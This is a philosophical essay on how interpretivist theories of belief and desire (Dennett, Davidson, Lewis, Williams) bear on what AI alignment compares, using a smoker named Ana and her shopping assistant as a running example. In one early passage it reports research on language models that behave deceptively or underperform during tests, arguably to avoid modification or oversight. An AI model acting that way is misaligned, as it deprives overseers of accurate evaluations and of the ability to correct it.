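# What an Aligned AI Matches If Human Values Are a Matter of Interpretation

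## What is being compared when an AI is called aligned

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to. Definitions of the term usually compare two things. For example, Stanford HAI's *What is AI Alignment?*, an explainer from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, defines it as making sure that a system's goals and behaviour match "what people actually want".

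To call an AI aligned is to compare its goals with what people want. Researchers have argued at length about whether current AI systems have goals, how anyone could find out what those goals are, and how training shapes them. Interpretivism, a position in the philosophy of mind that draws on Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, complicates the human side of the comparison, which has seemed more secure because people surely want things. Interpretivists hold that to want something is to be correctly interpretable as wanting it. On this view, a want is not a separate inner fact that an AI could locate and copy, so it becomes unclear what the AI's goals are supposed to match.

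A principal, a term from law and economics, is a person or group on whose behalf an AI system acts. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith list three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the models, and the end users. Principals can want different things, and Korinek and Balwit, in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two alignment problems according to whose goals count. But it is difficult to say what even a single principal wants.

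### Motives and conduct

In April 2018 the researcher Paul Christiano defined alignment in terms of motives, an idea already in circulation. He called an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". His model was a human assistant who works as hard as possible for H. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or guess wrongly what H wants, and still count as aligned. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano called this idea "intent alignment". His stereotypical example of failure was an AI that wants lots of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

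An AI has motivational alignment, the property Christiano described, if it is trying to do what its principals want, whether or not it succeeds. "Trying to do what they want" has two senses, and the difference matters later. An AI has behavioural alignment if its conduct is acceptable to its principals, whatever its goals are.

A well-meaning system can make mistakes, and a system with quite different goals can behave impeccably because good behaviour is useful to it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good conduct becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems grow more capable. It cites research on models that behave deceptively or underperform during tests, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. The worry is greatest when an AI has a real option of going rogue successfully, which is the situation the essay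 *Giving AIs safe motivations* addresses. Testers can hardly let a system try that, which is one reason to care about its motives.

In practice, most research deals with behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a synthesis discussed by more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries, gives a common definition of alignment in terms of an AI's "goals, values, and behaviours", but says scientists largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. It therefore describes the working definition as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

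Defining alignment by behaviour removes the AI's goals from the comparison, but the behaviour must still match what some person intends. Whether an AI's behaviour is "acceptable to its principals" also depends on human attitudes, and a person may accept in the evening what she deplored that morning. So if it is unclear what people want, defining alignment by behaviour doesn't avoid the problem.

### The side that draws the questions

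*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives a reason to be unsure about an AI's goals. People watching a dog near unattended food can more or less take its drives for granted, so they can work out from its movements what it believes about the food. With language models, the systems behind chatbots, the observer is unsure of both the drives and the beliefs, and has only the actions to go on.

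In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) survey a range of positions on whether models have beliefs and desires. Sceptics at one end regard such talk as a category error. Those who allow it as a useful fiction come next. Philosophers towards the other end think that if beliefs and desires best explain what a model does, we may ascribe them without looking inside. *Against Coercion* (2026), which falls on the less sceptical side, disputes the engineering view of models as tools without goals and treats safety rules as signals that a system weighs against the rest of its internal state.

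In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes language models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system quasi-desires something if its behaviour can be interpreted as desiring it, under a suitable scheme of interpretation. This definition allows work to continue while leaving open whether the system really desires anything. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the terms useful for describing Claude and notes that Chalmers offers them only as a stipulation.

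The definition of a quasi-desire is, word for word, the interpretivist's definition of a desire. If interpretivists are right about people, then the user's desire also consists only in being interpretable in the right way. The prefix "quasi-" is then misleading, because it suggests that the user has a real desire and the machine does not.

Some alignment researchers have questioned the human side of the comparison. Christiano wrote in 2018 that "what H wants" was even more problematic than "trying", and that clarifying it was part of the alignment problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* observes that existing methods assume people have fixed and consistent preferences, which real people do not. The longest critique is *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which rejects the idea that an AI is aligned with a person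 when it acts to satisfy her preferences as far as possible. The paper argues that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, and that it is unclear what alignment with someone means once her preferences change or conflict from one context to another.

One could accept all of these serious objections and still believe that there is a plain fact, at any given moment, about what a person wants. Interpretivism challenges that belief. An attribution is an interpreter's statement that someone or something has a certain belief, desire or goal. Many people are willing to think of an AI's goals as attributions. If a person's wants are attributions too, what does an aligned AI match?

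### Ana

Ana says every morning that she wants to stop smoking, but she smokes every evening. An AI assistant does her shopping and has to decide whether to include cigarettes in tonight's order.

On one reading, Ana values cigarettes and acts rationally. She has weighed the pleasure against the damage and prefers to smoke, and her morning announcements are just things smokers say, perhaps to placate a sister. On another reading, she values health but is weak-willed, so her announcements express what she cares about and her evening behavior is a lapse. On a third, she values her health, her cigarettes and deciding for herself. In that case, she would mind if an assistant removed the cigarettes from her order without telling her, even if her lungs benefited.

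None of these is far-fetched, and telling the assistant to be good to Ana doesn't help much. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude's helpfulness to reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions", which might favour leaving the cigarettes out. They also want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, which favours asking Ana. Both aims are reasonable, but how they apply tonight depends on what Ana is like.

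Researchers who infer values from behavior have terms for distinguishing such interpretations. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses three.

A policy is a rule for what an agent does in every possible situation. Ana's policy covers her mornings and evenings, but also an evening when the shop is shut, a week at a non-smoking friend's house, a day when the price doubles, and many situations she will never face. It specifies what she does in each situation, but not why she does it.

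A reward function represents what an agent values by giving a numerical score to each action in each situation. Lighting a cigarette on the balcony scores high if Ana values cigarettes and low if she values only her health.

A planner is a function that turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all of the agent's rationality and bias. A perfectly rational planner picks the policy that brings the highest total reward. A weak-willed planner might pick a policy that pursues reward until evening and then gives in to whatever is within reach. If a planner and a reward function together yield the observed policy, Armstrong and Mindermann call the pair a decomposition of that policy.

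| Reading of Ana | Reward function | Planner | Tonight's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values cigarettes, acts rationally | Smoking scores high; so does telling her sister she will stop | Picks the best total score | Includes cigarettes |
| Values health, is weak-willed | Smoking scores low | Follows the scores by day, yields to craving at night | Leaves them out |
| Values both, and values deciding for herself | Health and smoking both score; so does making the choice herself | Settles the conflict afresh each evening, usually for smoking | Depends on what she says when asked |

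Ana makes the same announcements and smokes the same cigarettes in every row, so an observer who knew her policy perfectly could predict her equally well on any of the three readings. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, in general, a policy alone never singles out a reward function. The choice of reading still matters to the assistant, because the readings differ on what it should buy.

### What would make a reading right

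Realism about goals is the view that goals are inner states whose content does not depend on how anyone interprets the agent. If realists are right, something in Ana makes one interpretation of her goals correct, and an interpreter who chose another would be mistaken even if his predictions never failed.

Interpretivists hold that what someone believes or wants depends on how she would be correctly interpreted. In *Interpretivism*, the philosopher Alex Byrne illustrates the view with an Ideal Interpreter, an idealised human being who knows the relevant facts about a subject but does not start out knowing what the subject believes or wants. On his formulation, someone has a belief if and only if such an interpreter, suitably informed, would be disposed to attribute it to her. The same goes for desires, so Ana wants to stop smoking if and only if the Ideal Interpreter would say that she does.

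This does not mean that Ana wants whatever anybody says she wants. Byrne distinguishes interpretivism from a relativist view that Dennett called "interpretationism", on which having a belief is like having style. (Other writers use the two words interchangeably.) Dennett rejected that view. He thought belief was a perfectly objective phenomenon, but one that an observer can discern only by adopting what he called the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, applies this first to AI systems and then to the reader, arguing that even the beliefs and desires we experience from within result from parts of the mind taking the intentional stance towards other parts, or towards the whole. The arguments for interpretivism need more discussion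 than this, but the view applies to people as well as machines.

Eliminativists deny that beliefs and desires exist. They think these words belong to a false theory of how minds work, much as talk of demons belonged to a false theory of illness. If they are right about people, all three readings of Ana are false, and "trying to do what she wants" describes nothing. Someone can be an eliminativist about some things and not others, and many people are eliminativists about a chatbot's desires but realists about their own.

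### Not knowing, and there being nothing to know

Underdetermination and indeterminacy look alike to the assistant. A question is underdetermined when the evidence fits several answers, one of which may still be true. For example, nobody knows how many cigarettes Ana smoked in 2019, because she kept no count and the surviving evidence fits many numbers, but she did smoke a particular number. If a question is indeterminate, no single answer is the true one. An example is the question of which minute of her life Ana became a smoker. Even a complete film of her youth would not settle it, because nothing about her picks out one minute over the next.

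The three readings of Ana could be a case of either. Armstrong and Mindermann write as if there were a "true decomposition" that observers cannot tell apart from its rivals, which would be underdetermination. Charlie Steiner, commenting on jbkjr's essay, pointed out that observers can form more than one intentional-stance model of the same human, depending on the observer, the environment and what the observer hopes to get from modelling. This is compatible with both.

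Underdetermination leads to indeterminacy only with a further premise. Byrne sets out the best-known example, an argument by the philosopher W. V. Quine about translating a completely unfamiliar language. Quine argued that a speaker's dispositions to behave do not determine what her words mean. He also thought that nothing else could determine it, so he concluded that there are no facts about meaning. Without the second premise, he would have shown only that behaviour is not enough evidence. Likewise, someone who moves from "Ana's behaviour fits three readings" to "none of them is the true one" has assumed that only behaviour could make a reading true. A realist who expects to find the answer in Ana's brain will reject that assumption.

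Interpretivists need not think that Ana's case is indeterminate. There may be a single best interpretation of her, in which case there is a definite fact about what she wants. But Dennett and Davidson both accepted that it is at least sometimes indeterminate exactly what a person believes or desires. Byrne asks whether an Ideal Interpreter could then attribute a belief to one of two physically identical people in identical surroundings and withhold it from the other. He answers that she should say of both that it is indeterminate whether they have the belief. On this account, an interpreter can be right or wrong in judging that something is indeterminate, and she can't just pick whichever reading she likes.

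If the readings are merely underdetermined, the shopping assistant can assign a 70 per cent probability to the weak-will reading, look for more evidence, and hedge in the meantime. If what Ana wants is indeterminate, no reading is true, so the 70 per cent can't be the probability that one is. The number could still guide what the assistant orders, but only as a weight that someone has chosen.

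## Interpretivism about what people want

Interpretivists disagree about who the interpreter is, what she should aim for, and whether anything is left to know once she has finished. They write mostly about belief, and discuss desire alongside it because an interpreter can seldom attribute one without the other. Ana's evening cigarette shows a desire to smoke only if she believes she is holding a cigarette.

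### The Ideal Interpreter

Byrne treats interpretivism as the a priori thesis that our best judgements about someone's beliefs and desires necessarily match the truth about them. People could establish this by reflection, without evidence from neuroscience. He compares it with a view of morality on which a state of affairs is good if and only if an idealised Impartial Observer would judge it good. On this view, the Observer can't be wrong about goodness, though ordinary people and whole societies can be.

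The thesis would be empty if "ideal" meant "always right about what people want", so Byrne doesn't define the interpreter as infallible. He also doesn't think the thesis explains what beliefs and desires are made of, since the interpreter has beliefs of her own. An interpretivist account must also need the interpreter. Suppose someone claimed that to want a cigarette is to be disposed to say "I want a cigarette". One could describe an interpreter who listens for those words, but the claim doesn't need her, so it would not be interpretivism.

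Byrne finds two different kinds of interpreter in the literature. The one he associates with Dennett interprets people as we all interpret our friends, but does so perfectly, with hidden cameras and an unfailing memory. The one he associates with Davidson works like a scientist in a completely unfamiliar country, recording which sounds people make in which conditions.

Byrne thinks both fail, and one reason is that some beliefs never show in behaviour. Someone walking alone in a forest glimpses a rabbit in the grass and forgets it a moment later. She certainly believed there was a rabbit ahead, but nothing she did showed it. To detect the belief, an interpreter would have to know what she would have done in other circumstances, such as meeting a rabbit hunter round the bend. No ordinary observer has a stock of such knowledge, so Byrne doubts that idealising an ordinary observer could justify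 the thesis. The difficulty is at least as great for desires. Ana might wish for ten seconds on a bus that she had become a nurse, and never mention it.

### Prediction and intelligibility

Dennett's early example was a chess-playing computer. Such machines are far too complicated for anyone to get much use out of predicting their next move from their physical make-up or design. It works better to treat the computer as an opponent that wants to win and can see a fair number of moves ahead. Dennett later turned this strategy into an account of belief. In a passage Byrne quotes, Dennett held that to really believe something is to have that belief in "the best (most predictive) interpretation".

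In a 1991 essay called "Real Patterns", Dennett explained how beliefs could be real on this account. Data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item. Someone who knows that Ana craves nicotine by nine o'clock can predict in a sentence what a physicist could work out only by tracking an enormous number of particles. The pattern was there before anyone noticed it, but the same behaviour may contain more than one. As Curry reports in *Interpretivism and norms* (2020), Dennett accepted that two ways of interpreting a person could both be reliable and compact over the long run and still disagree on crucial cases. He thought no deeper fact would then make one of them a description of the person's real beliefs, but that such cases hardly ever arise in practice.

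Ana may be such a case. The three readings of what she wants predict her behavior equally well, so only compactness could favor one over the others. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity does not solve the problem of choosing among equally predictive readings.

Davidson's interpreter starts with less evidence. She notes which sentences people hold true, and when, in a language nobody has translated. Suppose a man holds "es regnet" true whenever rain falls. She could take the sentence to mean that it is raining and credit him with a true belief. She could also take it to mean that the sun is shining and credit him with a persistent error about the weather. Both interpretations fit what he says and when he says it. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson concluded that an interpreter has to assign beliefs and meanings together, because she cannot settle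 what a speaker believes first and then use that to work out what he means.

Davidson relied on a principle of charity to stop the interpreter from pairing odd meanings with odd beliefs indefinitely. The interpreter should read the speaker as being, by the interpreter's own standards, mostly right about the world and mostly consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*, Davidson thought that something counts as a mind only if it meets certain standards of rationality, so an interpreter who found no rationality in a creature would have found no beliefs either. He also thought that interpretation never finishes, because new evidence can always suggest a better reading of what someone did years ago.

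According to Curry, Dennett thinks an interpreter should make people as predictable as possible, while Davidson thinks an interpreter should make them as intelligible as possible. An interpretation that does one often does the other, but not always. For example, Ana's sister can predict her very well with "she always caves by nine", but that does little to explain what Ana sees in caving.

### Lewis's two principles

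Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including every particle in him, his whole history, and what would have happened to him had things gone differently, but nothing about what he believes, desires or means. He used this all-knowing interpreter to dramatise a question about how the physical facts settle the facts about Karl's mind, "how do the facts determine these facts?", rather than to ask how anyone could find them out. The interpreter can resolve the rabbit case, because the physical facts include what the walker would have said to the hunter.

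Lewis proposed six principles that a correct interpretation of Karl should at least roughly satisfy. Four of them concern his language. The other two, Rationalization and Charity, settle his beliefs and desires.

Under Rationalization, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, the interpretation should give him beliefs and desires that make it good for his arm to go up. Lewis spelled this out with decision theory. The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each is given the action. Of all the things Karl might do at a given moment, the one he does should have the highest expected utility, or tie for it.

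Charity requires us to interpret Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire. We judge this by our own opinions, which Lewis defended by asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" But a charitable interpreter also allows for Karl's circumstances. If he has spent his life among misleading evidence, the interpreter gives him the false beliefs that we would have formed in his place. Lewis suggested that a single method of learning from experience should lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his, and that a single set of basic values should yield our desires given our beliefs and Karl's desires given his. He required this only approximately, because upbringing makes a difference and Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel.

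Rationalization favours the reading of Ana on which smoking serves her ends, while charity arguably favours one on which she cares about her health as most of us do, although most of us also enjoy some things that are bad for us.

Lewis expected conflicts like this. When no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly, several compromises may do equally well, and what the person wants is partly indeterminate. His example was the confused desires of a compulsive thief, who is not so different from Ana. He refused to accept that two different interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly. If someone proved that his principles allowed this, he wrote, it would only show that we had not yet found all the principles. He called this a credo, which is fair, since it makes his theory very difficult to refute by example.

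### Fit and humanity

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis divided the constraints differently. Principles of fit connect an interpretation with the causes and effects of a person's inner states. An intention to raise one's hand should typically cause the hand to go up. If round things in front of the eyes typically cause a state, it is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round.

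Lewis gave a simplified version in which an interpretation of a person consists of two functions, here called P and U. P assigns a probability to every possible world, where a world is a complete way things might be. U scores each world by how desirable it is. When the person receives evidence e, she updates P to P(· | e) by discarding the worlds that e rules out and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. The pair fits her if, for every course of evidence e she might receive, she would then do whatever has the highest expected utility according to P(· | e) and U.

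This is demanding because it covers what Ana would do after any evidence, including evidence she will never get. Even so, Lewis proved that fit alone allows preposterous interpretations. He calls two worlds equivalent if the person has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. Fit depends on the total probability of each class of equivalent worlds and the average utility within it, not on which world in the class has which probability and utility. So swapping the probabilities and utilities of equivalent worlds can turn a sensible interpretation into an absurd one that fits exactly as well.

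For example, suppose Ana is deciding whether to sign a will that leaves her flat to her nephew. He will inherit it only when she dies, so she will never see how things turn out. On a sensible interpretation, she gives him a 90 per cent chance of a good life with the flat and 40 per cent without it. She scores a good life for him at 10 and a bad one at 0. The expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9 for signing and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for not signing, and she signs.

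Swapping the numbers produces a malevolent Ana, who gives her nephew a 90 per cent chance of a bad life with the flat and 40 per cent without it, and scores a bad life at 10 and a good one at 0. Signing still has an expected score of 9 and not signing 4, so she signs, just as loving Ana does. If one makes the swap throughout P and U, the two would also make the same choice after any evidence that might have reached them beforehand.

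Nobody would take the second interpretation seriously, and Lewis wanted a theory that explains why. He added principles of humanity, under which we should interpret people as having attitudes we would consider reasonable for someone who has lived their life. Malevolent Ana has an unreasonable belief and an unreasonable desire. Everything she has seen suggests that young people do better with somewhere to live, but she expects the opposite in the one case she will never observe. She also wants her nephew to be miserable for its own sake.

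Lewis never gave a full list of these principles. *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott's defence of Lewis against his critics and some of his admirers, collects what he did say about them. Some principles limit basic desires, the things people want for their own sake. Tastes differ, and someone might want mud to make a pot or win a bet, but "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". Others limit what people find plausible before they have any evidence. There is also a presumption against bizarrely gerrymandered contents, such as a basic desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks.

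All of these presumptions can be overridden. Someone who announces that she'll take up a gerrymandered goal to tease philosophers, and then pursues it, may really have it. But on Lewis's view, for a state to have a certain content just is for the best interpretation to assign it that content, and naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation good. He therefore denied that the presumption in favour of natural contents is a psychological discovery, or a guess that interpreters make because they lack evidence. What alignment researchers call "normative assumptions" play much the same role.

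Lewis thought our everyday understanding of people implicitly defines belief and desire. On that understanding, we expect only "a modicum of rationality" from people, and we expect them to cut corners and make mistakes. Many readers have taken Lewis to mean that an interpreter should make people as rational as possible, but Elliott shows convincingly that he didn't. An interpreter can therefore make Ana too rational by inventing a clever purpose for every cigarette, when the more ordinary and more accurate explanation is that she gave in.

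### Reasonable in substance

Robert Williams has developed the most detailed recent version of this approach, and he thinks the correct interpretation maximises something. In a summary of his book *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021), he begins with simpler cases of representation. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms, and it represents the temperature because its function is to respond to the temperature. Williams gives a similar account of perception and of the intentions that control movement. Beliefs and desires lie between these two, and function alone doesn't settle their content, since a desire for world peace can work properly without ever bringing about any peace.

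To settle which interpretation of someone's inner states is correct, Williams adds facts about which evidence justifies which beliefs, and which beliefs and desires justify which actions. The correct interpretation is the one that makes her most rational given those facts. In *Reply to Critics* (2021), he calls this the most "reason-responsive" interpretation.

This is rationality in a substantive sense, which requires more than consistency. Malevolent Ana is perfectly consistent, since she does exactly what her beliefs and desires recommend, but she is insensitive to the evidence that a flat would help her nephew. Another reading of Ana may include that sensitivity, which would make it a better reading in that respect.

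A reasonable person can also have false beliefs. Williams discusses Sally, who repeatedly sees red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do so. In fact, a demon is hitting them with a tennis racquet whenever it likes. Williams holds that Sally's false belief is justified because it is the best explanation of what she has seen. A good interpreter should therefore attribute that belief to her, even though it is false.

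If the correct interpretation of Ana is the one on which she responds best to her reasons, then what she wants depends partly on whether the pleasure of an evening cigarette is a good reason to risk harming her lungs. Lewis's talk of common sense tends to make this consequence seem less stark. Two interpreters could agree on everything Ana does and still disagree about what she wants, because they disagree about what is worth wanting. Williams can say that at most one of them is right, but only because his theory already includes facts about justification.

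Elliott objects to Williams settling what a person's options are before interpreting her beliefs. Williams does this to try to rule out the "option-fatalist", an agent who is always certain that the only action open to her is the one she then performs. Because she sees no alternative, whatever she does trivially has the highest expected utility. Elliott would settle options and beliefs together, and rule out the option-fatalist because someone who started with reasonable views and had lived an ordinary life would hardly have come to believe that she never has a choice.

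### Inner states and temperature scales

Lewis was a realist about beliefs and desires. Byrne says Lewis "is certainly not an interpretivist", because the interpreter in his story is only a dramatic device. Lewis opens *Reduction of Mind* by calling himself "a realist and a reductive materialist about mind", although he adds that he doesn't know whether he is a functionalist, because people dispute the term so much.

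On Elliott's reading, Lewis held that a desire is an inner physical state that plays a causal role specified by common-sense psychology. The state must typically play that role in members of the person's kind, but it need not do so in that person. Lewis came to regard his 1974 paper as too behaviouristic, because it seemed to match beliefs and desires directly with a single person's evidence and behaviour.

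Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, explained the correction with a pocket calculator. In a certain Texas Instruments model, a particular hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17. Suppose one calculator is defective, and this state does not play its usual role in it. We would still say that the number is in register 17, because that is what the state is in calculators of this model. Similarly, Karl might desire fame because he is in the state that counts as a desire for fame in human beings generally, even though the best interpretation of Karl alone would not attribute that desire to him.

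So Ana could want to stop smoking even if nothing she does shows it. It would be enough for her to be in a state that, in most people, leads to stopping. But the answer may depend on whether her kind is human beings or people addicted to nicotine, in whom the same state may typically lead to little more than saying they will stop. Lewis admitted that it can be unclear which kind matters, and he counted this as another source of indeterminacy. When the best schemes of interpretation tie, he suggested that we can credit someone only with the attitudes on which the schemes agree, or "more daringly" with all the attitudes that any of them assigns. The first policy might leave Ana with few desires about cigarettes, and the second might leave her with contradictory ones.

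Lewis's position therefore has a realist part and an interpretivist part. The states are in the head, and they cause behaviour whether or not anybody interprets it. Yet he held that someone counts as desiring fame because the best scheme for interpreting creatures like her assigns her that desire. This makes him an interpretivist in the broad sense, though not in Byrne's. Elliott remarks that philosophers disagree widely about what interpretivism is, and he sees little value in the label. But it matters that Lewis's account doesn't depend on any actual interpreter's opinion.

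Davidson gave interpretation a larger role but still denied that it makes people's minds a matter of opinion. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. The same water can be 32 degrees on one scale and 0 on the other, and both readings are correct. According to Curry, Davidson accepted only this weak sort of indeterminacy. Whichever scheme an interpreter uses, there is a correct answer to whether someone has a given attitude, just as there is a correct answer to whether the temperature is below freezing. Davidson saw no reason to allow, as Dennett did, that two conflicting attributions might be equally good.

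Lewis also used temperature, but for a different purpose. Elliott traces the comparison to a letter in which Lewis likens the contents of beliefs to the numbers on a temperature scale. Molecules move whether or not we assign numbers to their motion, and we use the numbers to keep track of what causes what. Lewis thought we use contents in a similar way, to keep track of brain states.

Davidson's comparison is reassuring only if people can convert one interpretation into the other without changing anything that matters, which seems doubtful in Ana's case. No conversion table turns "wants her nephew to flourish" into "wants her nephew to suffer". What an assistant should put in tonight's order also depends on which interpretation of her smoking it uses.

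### What perfectly rational preferences leave open

We might hope to do better by assuming that Ana is perfectly rational and that we know all her preferences. Decision theorists have proved representation theorems, which show that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, there is a P and a U such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. If there were only one such pair, her preferences would reveal both what she believes and what she wants. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that the best case for Lewis and Davidson's approach depends on such a theorem.

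The theorem comes from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which people have preferences between propositions, much as they prefer one item of news to another. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. A proposition that is bound to be true is no news, and has utility 0.

Suppose Ana is waiting for the result of a lung scan, which will show that her lungs have improved, stayed the same or got worse. Here are two interpretations of her, one gloomy and one hopeful, with every nontrivial proposition she could learn about the result.

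| News | Gloomy: P | Gloomy: U | P × U | Hopeful: P | Hopeful: U | P × U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Improved or the same | 0.6 | 1.33 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| The same | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Improved or worse | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| The same or worse | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −1.33 | −0.8 |
| Worse | 0.4 | −2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −4 | −0.8 |

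The probabilities of the three results add up to 1 on both interpretations. The utility of a combined proposition is the sum of its parts' products divided by the sum of their probabilities. For "improved or the same", this gives 0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 1.33 on the gloomy interpretation and 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1 on the hopeful one. Both interpretations give the same product in every row and the same ranking from top to bottom, with a tie in the middle. Yet gloomy Ana thinks bad news is twice as likely as good news and minds it moderately, while hopeful Ana thinks good news is twice as likely but dreads bad news.

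These numbers come from a general recipe, which multiplies the probability of each result by 1 + U/4 and divides its utility by the same factor, so the product of the two stays the same. The probabilities still add up to 1 because the probability-weighted average of U over all the results is 0. As long as the factor stays positive, a proposition with a higher U also gets a higher new utility, U ÷ (1 + U/4), so the order stays the same however finely one divides up the possibilities. In this respect the recipe resembles converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, which never makes the cooler of two days the warmer one. But the recipe also reverses which result Ana thinks more likely.

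Hattiangadi and Stefánsson go too far in claiming that there is a reversal like this for any two logically independent propositions whose products are not close to zero. If Ana found two propositions equally desirable, the recipe would multiply both probabilities by the same factor, and the more likely one would remain more likely. Their own example, which compares snow in London plus a successful career with snow in Copenhagen plus a successful career, works only for someone who cares where it snows. But the claim is true if restricted to propositions that differ in desirability, and it is still damaging, because most of the things people hope for and fear are not equally desirable.

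We could use a bet on the scan to choose between the interpretations of Ana only if we knew that ten pounds would be worth as much to her after bad news as after good. On the hopeful interpretation, the money would be worth more to her after bad news, which exactly offsets the lower probability of bad news. P is unique if Ana's desires have no upper limit, so that for anything she might hope for there is always something better. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people are like that, or that they would have to be in order to have beliefs at all.

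They present the interpretivist with a trilemma, because each known way of avoiding underdetermination leads to another problem. One is that the theory may no longer apply to real people. Leonard Savage's theory yields a unique P, but only for someone with preferences about "constant acts", which have the same outcome whatever the world is like. Even a later version that needs just two constant acts requires an action with the same consequence whether a meteorite kills everyone soon or humanity survives for another 200,000 years, and no sensible person thinks she could do such a thing.

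Or the theory may rely on facts that an interpreter can't discover from physical facts alone. James Joyce starts with a person's preferences and adds a separate fact about which of two things she thinks is more likely. This solves the mathematical problem by assuming part of what the interpreter was supposed to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals, such as "if dinner is chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it is beef, there will be beer". An interpreter can offer someone chicken with wine or beef with beer and see which she takes, but no choice of dinner would reveal how she ranks the conditionals.

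Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that people have determinate attitudes that an interpretation must recover. An interpretivist could reject this and say that where Ana's preferences don't settle what her attitudes are, there is no fact about them. But then there would be no fact about whether she expects good news or bad, which is hard to believe of someone who has been lying awake over it.

Elliott has a better reply, at least on Lewis's behalf. Lewis never claimed that preferences alone settle what a person believes and wants. The theorems impose strong conditions to secure strong conclusions, and nothing in common sense suggests that Karl has to meet those conditions to have a mind. Elliott concludes that an ideally rational person's preferences do not always determine her probabilities and utilities, but he denies that Lewis needed them to.

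Elliott also doubts that we can read preferences off choices without considering beliefs. Karl is cycling along a path when he sees another cyclist coming towards him in his lane. He would most like to change lanes. His second choice is to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and his third is to stop. To check that he prefers carrying on to stopping, we might make it impossible for him to change lanes and watch what he does. But he would have to notice that he couldn't change lanes, and he might then suppose that the other cyclist couldn't either, and stop. So what we can infer about his preferences depends on what he learned when his options changed. This is why Lewis's principle of fit concerns what people would do after different evidence, not just what they would choose from different sets of options.

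In Ana's case, then, we should ask what she has heard. If her doctor has told her that most people with her history get worse, the gloomy interpretation is more reasonable for someone with her experiences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson anticipate this argument and object that an interpreter would first need to know how Ana understands her evidence and what she believed before she got it. Elliott replies that Lewis's interpreter doesn't need to know any of this first, because he solves for her experiences, beliefs and desires together.

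That answers the charge of circularity, but it does not show that there is only one solution. Lewis thought that fit leaves content badly underdetermined, even when it covers every possible course of evidence. The principle of humanity has to settle the rest, and Lewis wrote only a few sentences about it, along with the saucer of mud example. If the doctor has said nothing, it may be entirely reasonable for Ana to be either hopeful or gloomy.

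### The priest and the deacon

Lewis drew his principles from common sense, assuming it is much the same for everyone. Curry questions that assumption with a story about a Catholic parish. A woman comes to mass every Sunday, says the creed, attends every barbecue, and tells her Bible study group that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". The deacon thinks she does not believe in the resurrection, but the young priest thinks she does, because he regards thoughtful participation in church life as the surest sign of belief. They agree about everything she does, thinks and feels, which raises the question of whether either of them is wrong.

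Dennett would ask whether the priest or the deacon can better predict the woman, and Davidson would ask which of them makes her more intelligible. Bruno Mölder would ask which of them follows the standards of their community. Curry thinks each philosopher has picked out one of many purposes for attributing beliefs. People do it to predict and understand one another, but also to pass judgement, hold each other to account and manage impressions. Curry cites research suggesting that children in different cultures learn to think about beliefs differently, and that people form more nuanced pictures of the minds of those in their own group than of outsiders. He sees no reason to expect all these purposes to favour the same interpretation, and concludes that the woman believes in the resurrection relative to the priest's way of understanding belief but not relative to the deacon's.

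The evidence doesn't fully support Curry's conclusion. It shows that people interpret each other in different ways and for different reasons, which is compatible with some of them doing it badly. Lewis could say that common sense contains a better answer than the deacon has found. But he would then have to explain why one purpose should take precedence over the rest, and Curry is right that the existing accounts mostly assert this without explaining it. Curry also concedes that the disagreements are usually small, because people who grow up together learn to see minds, and to have minds, in similar ways.

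Curry writes about belief, but his argument seems to apply just as well to desire. Ana's sister says that Ana wants to stop smoking, partly to hold Ana to it. The man at the corner shop has Ana's brand on the counter before she reaches it. When he says that she wants her cigarettes, he is predicting what she will do, and he is usually right.

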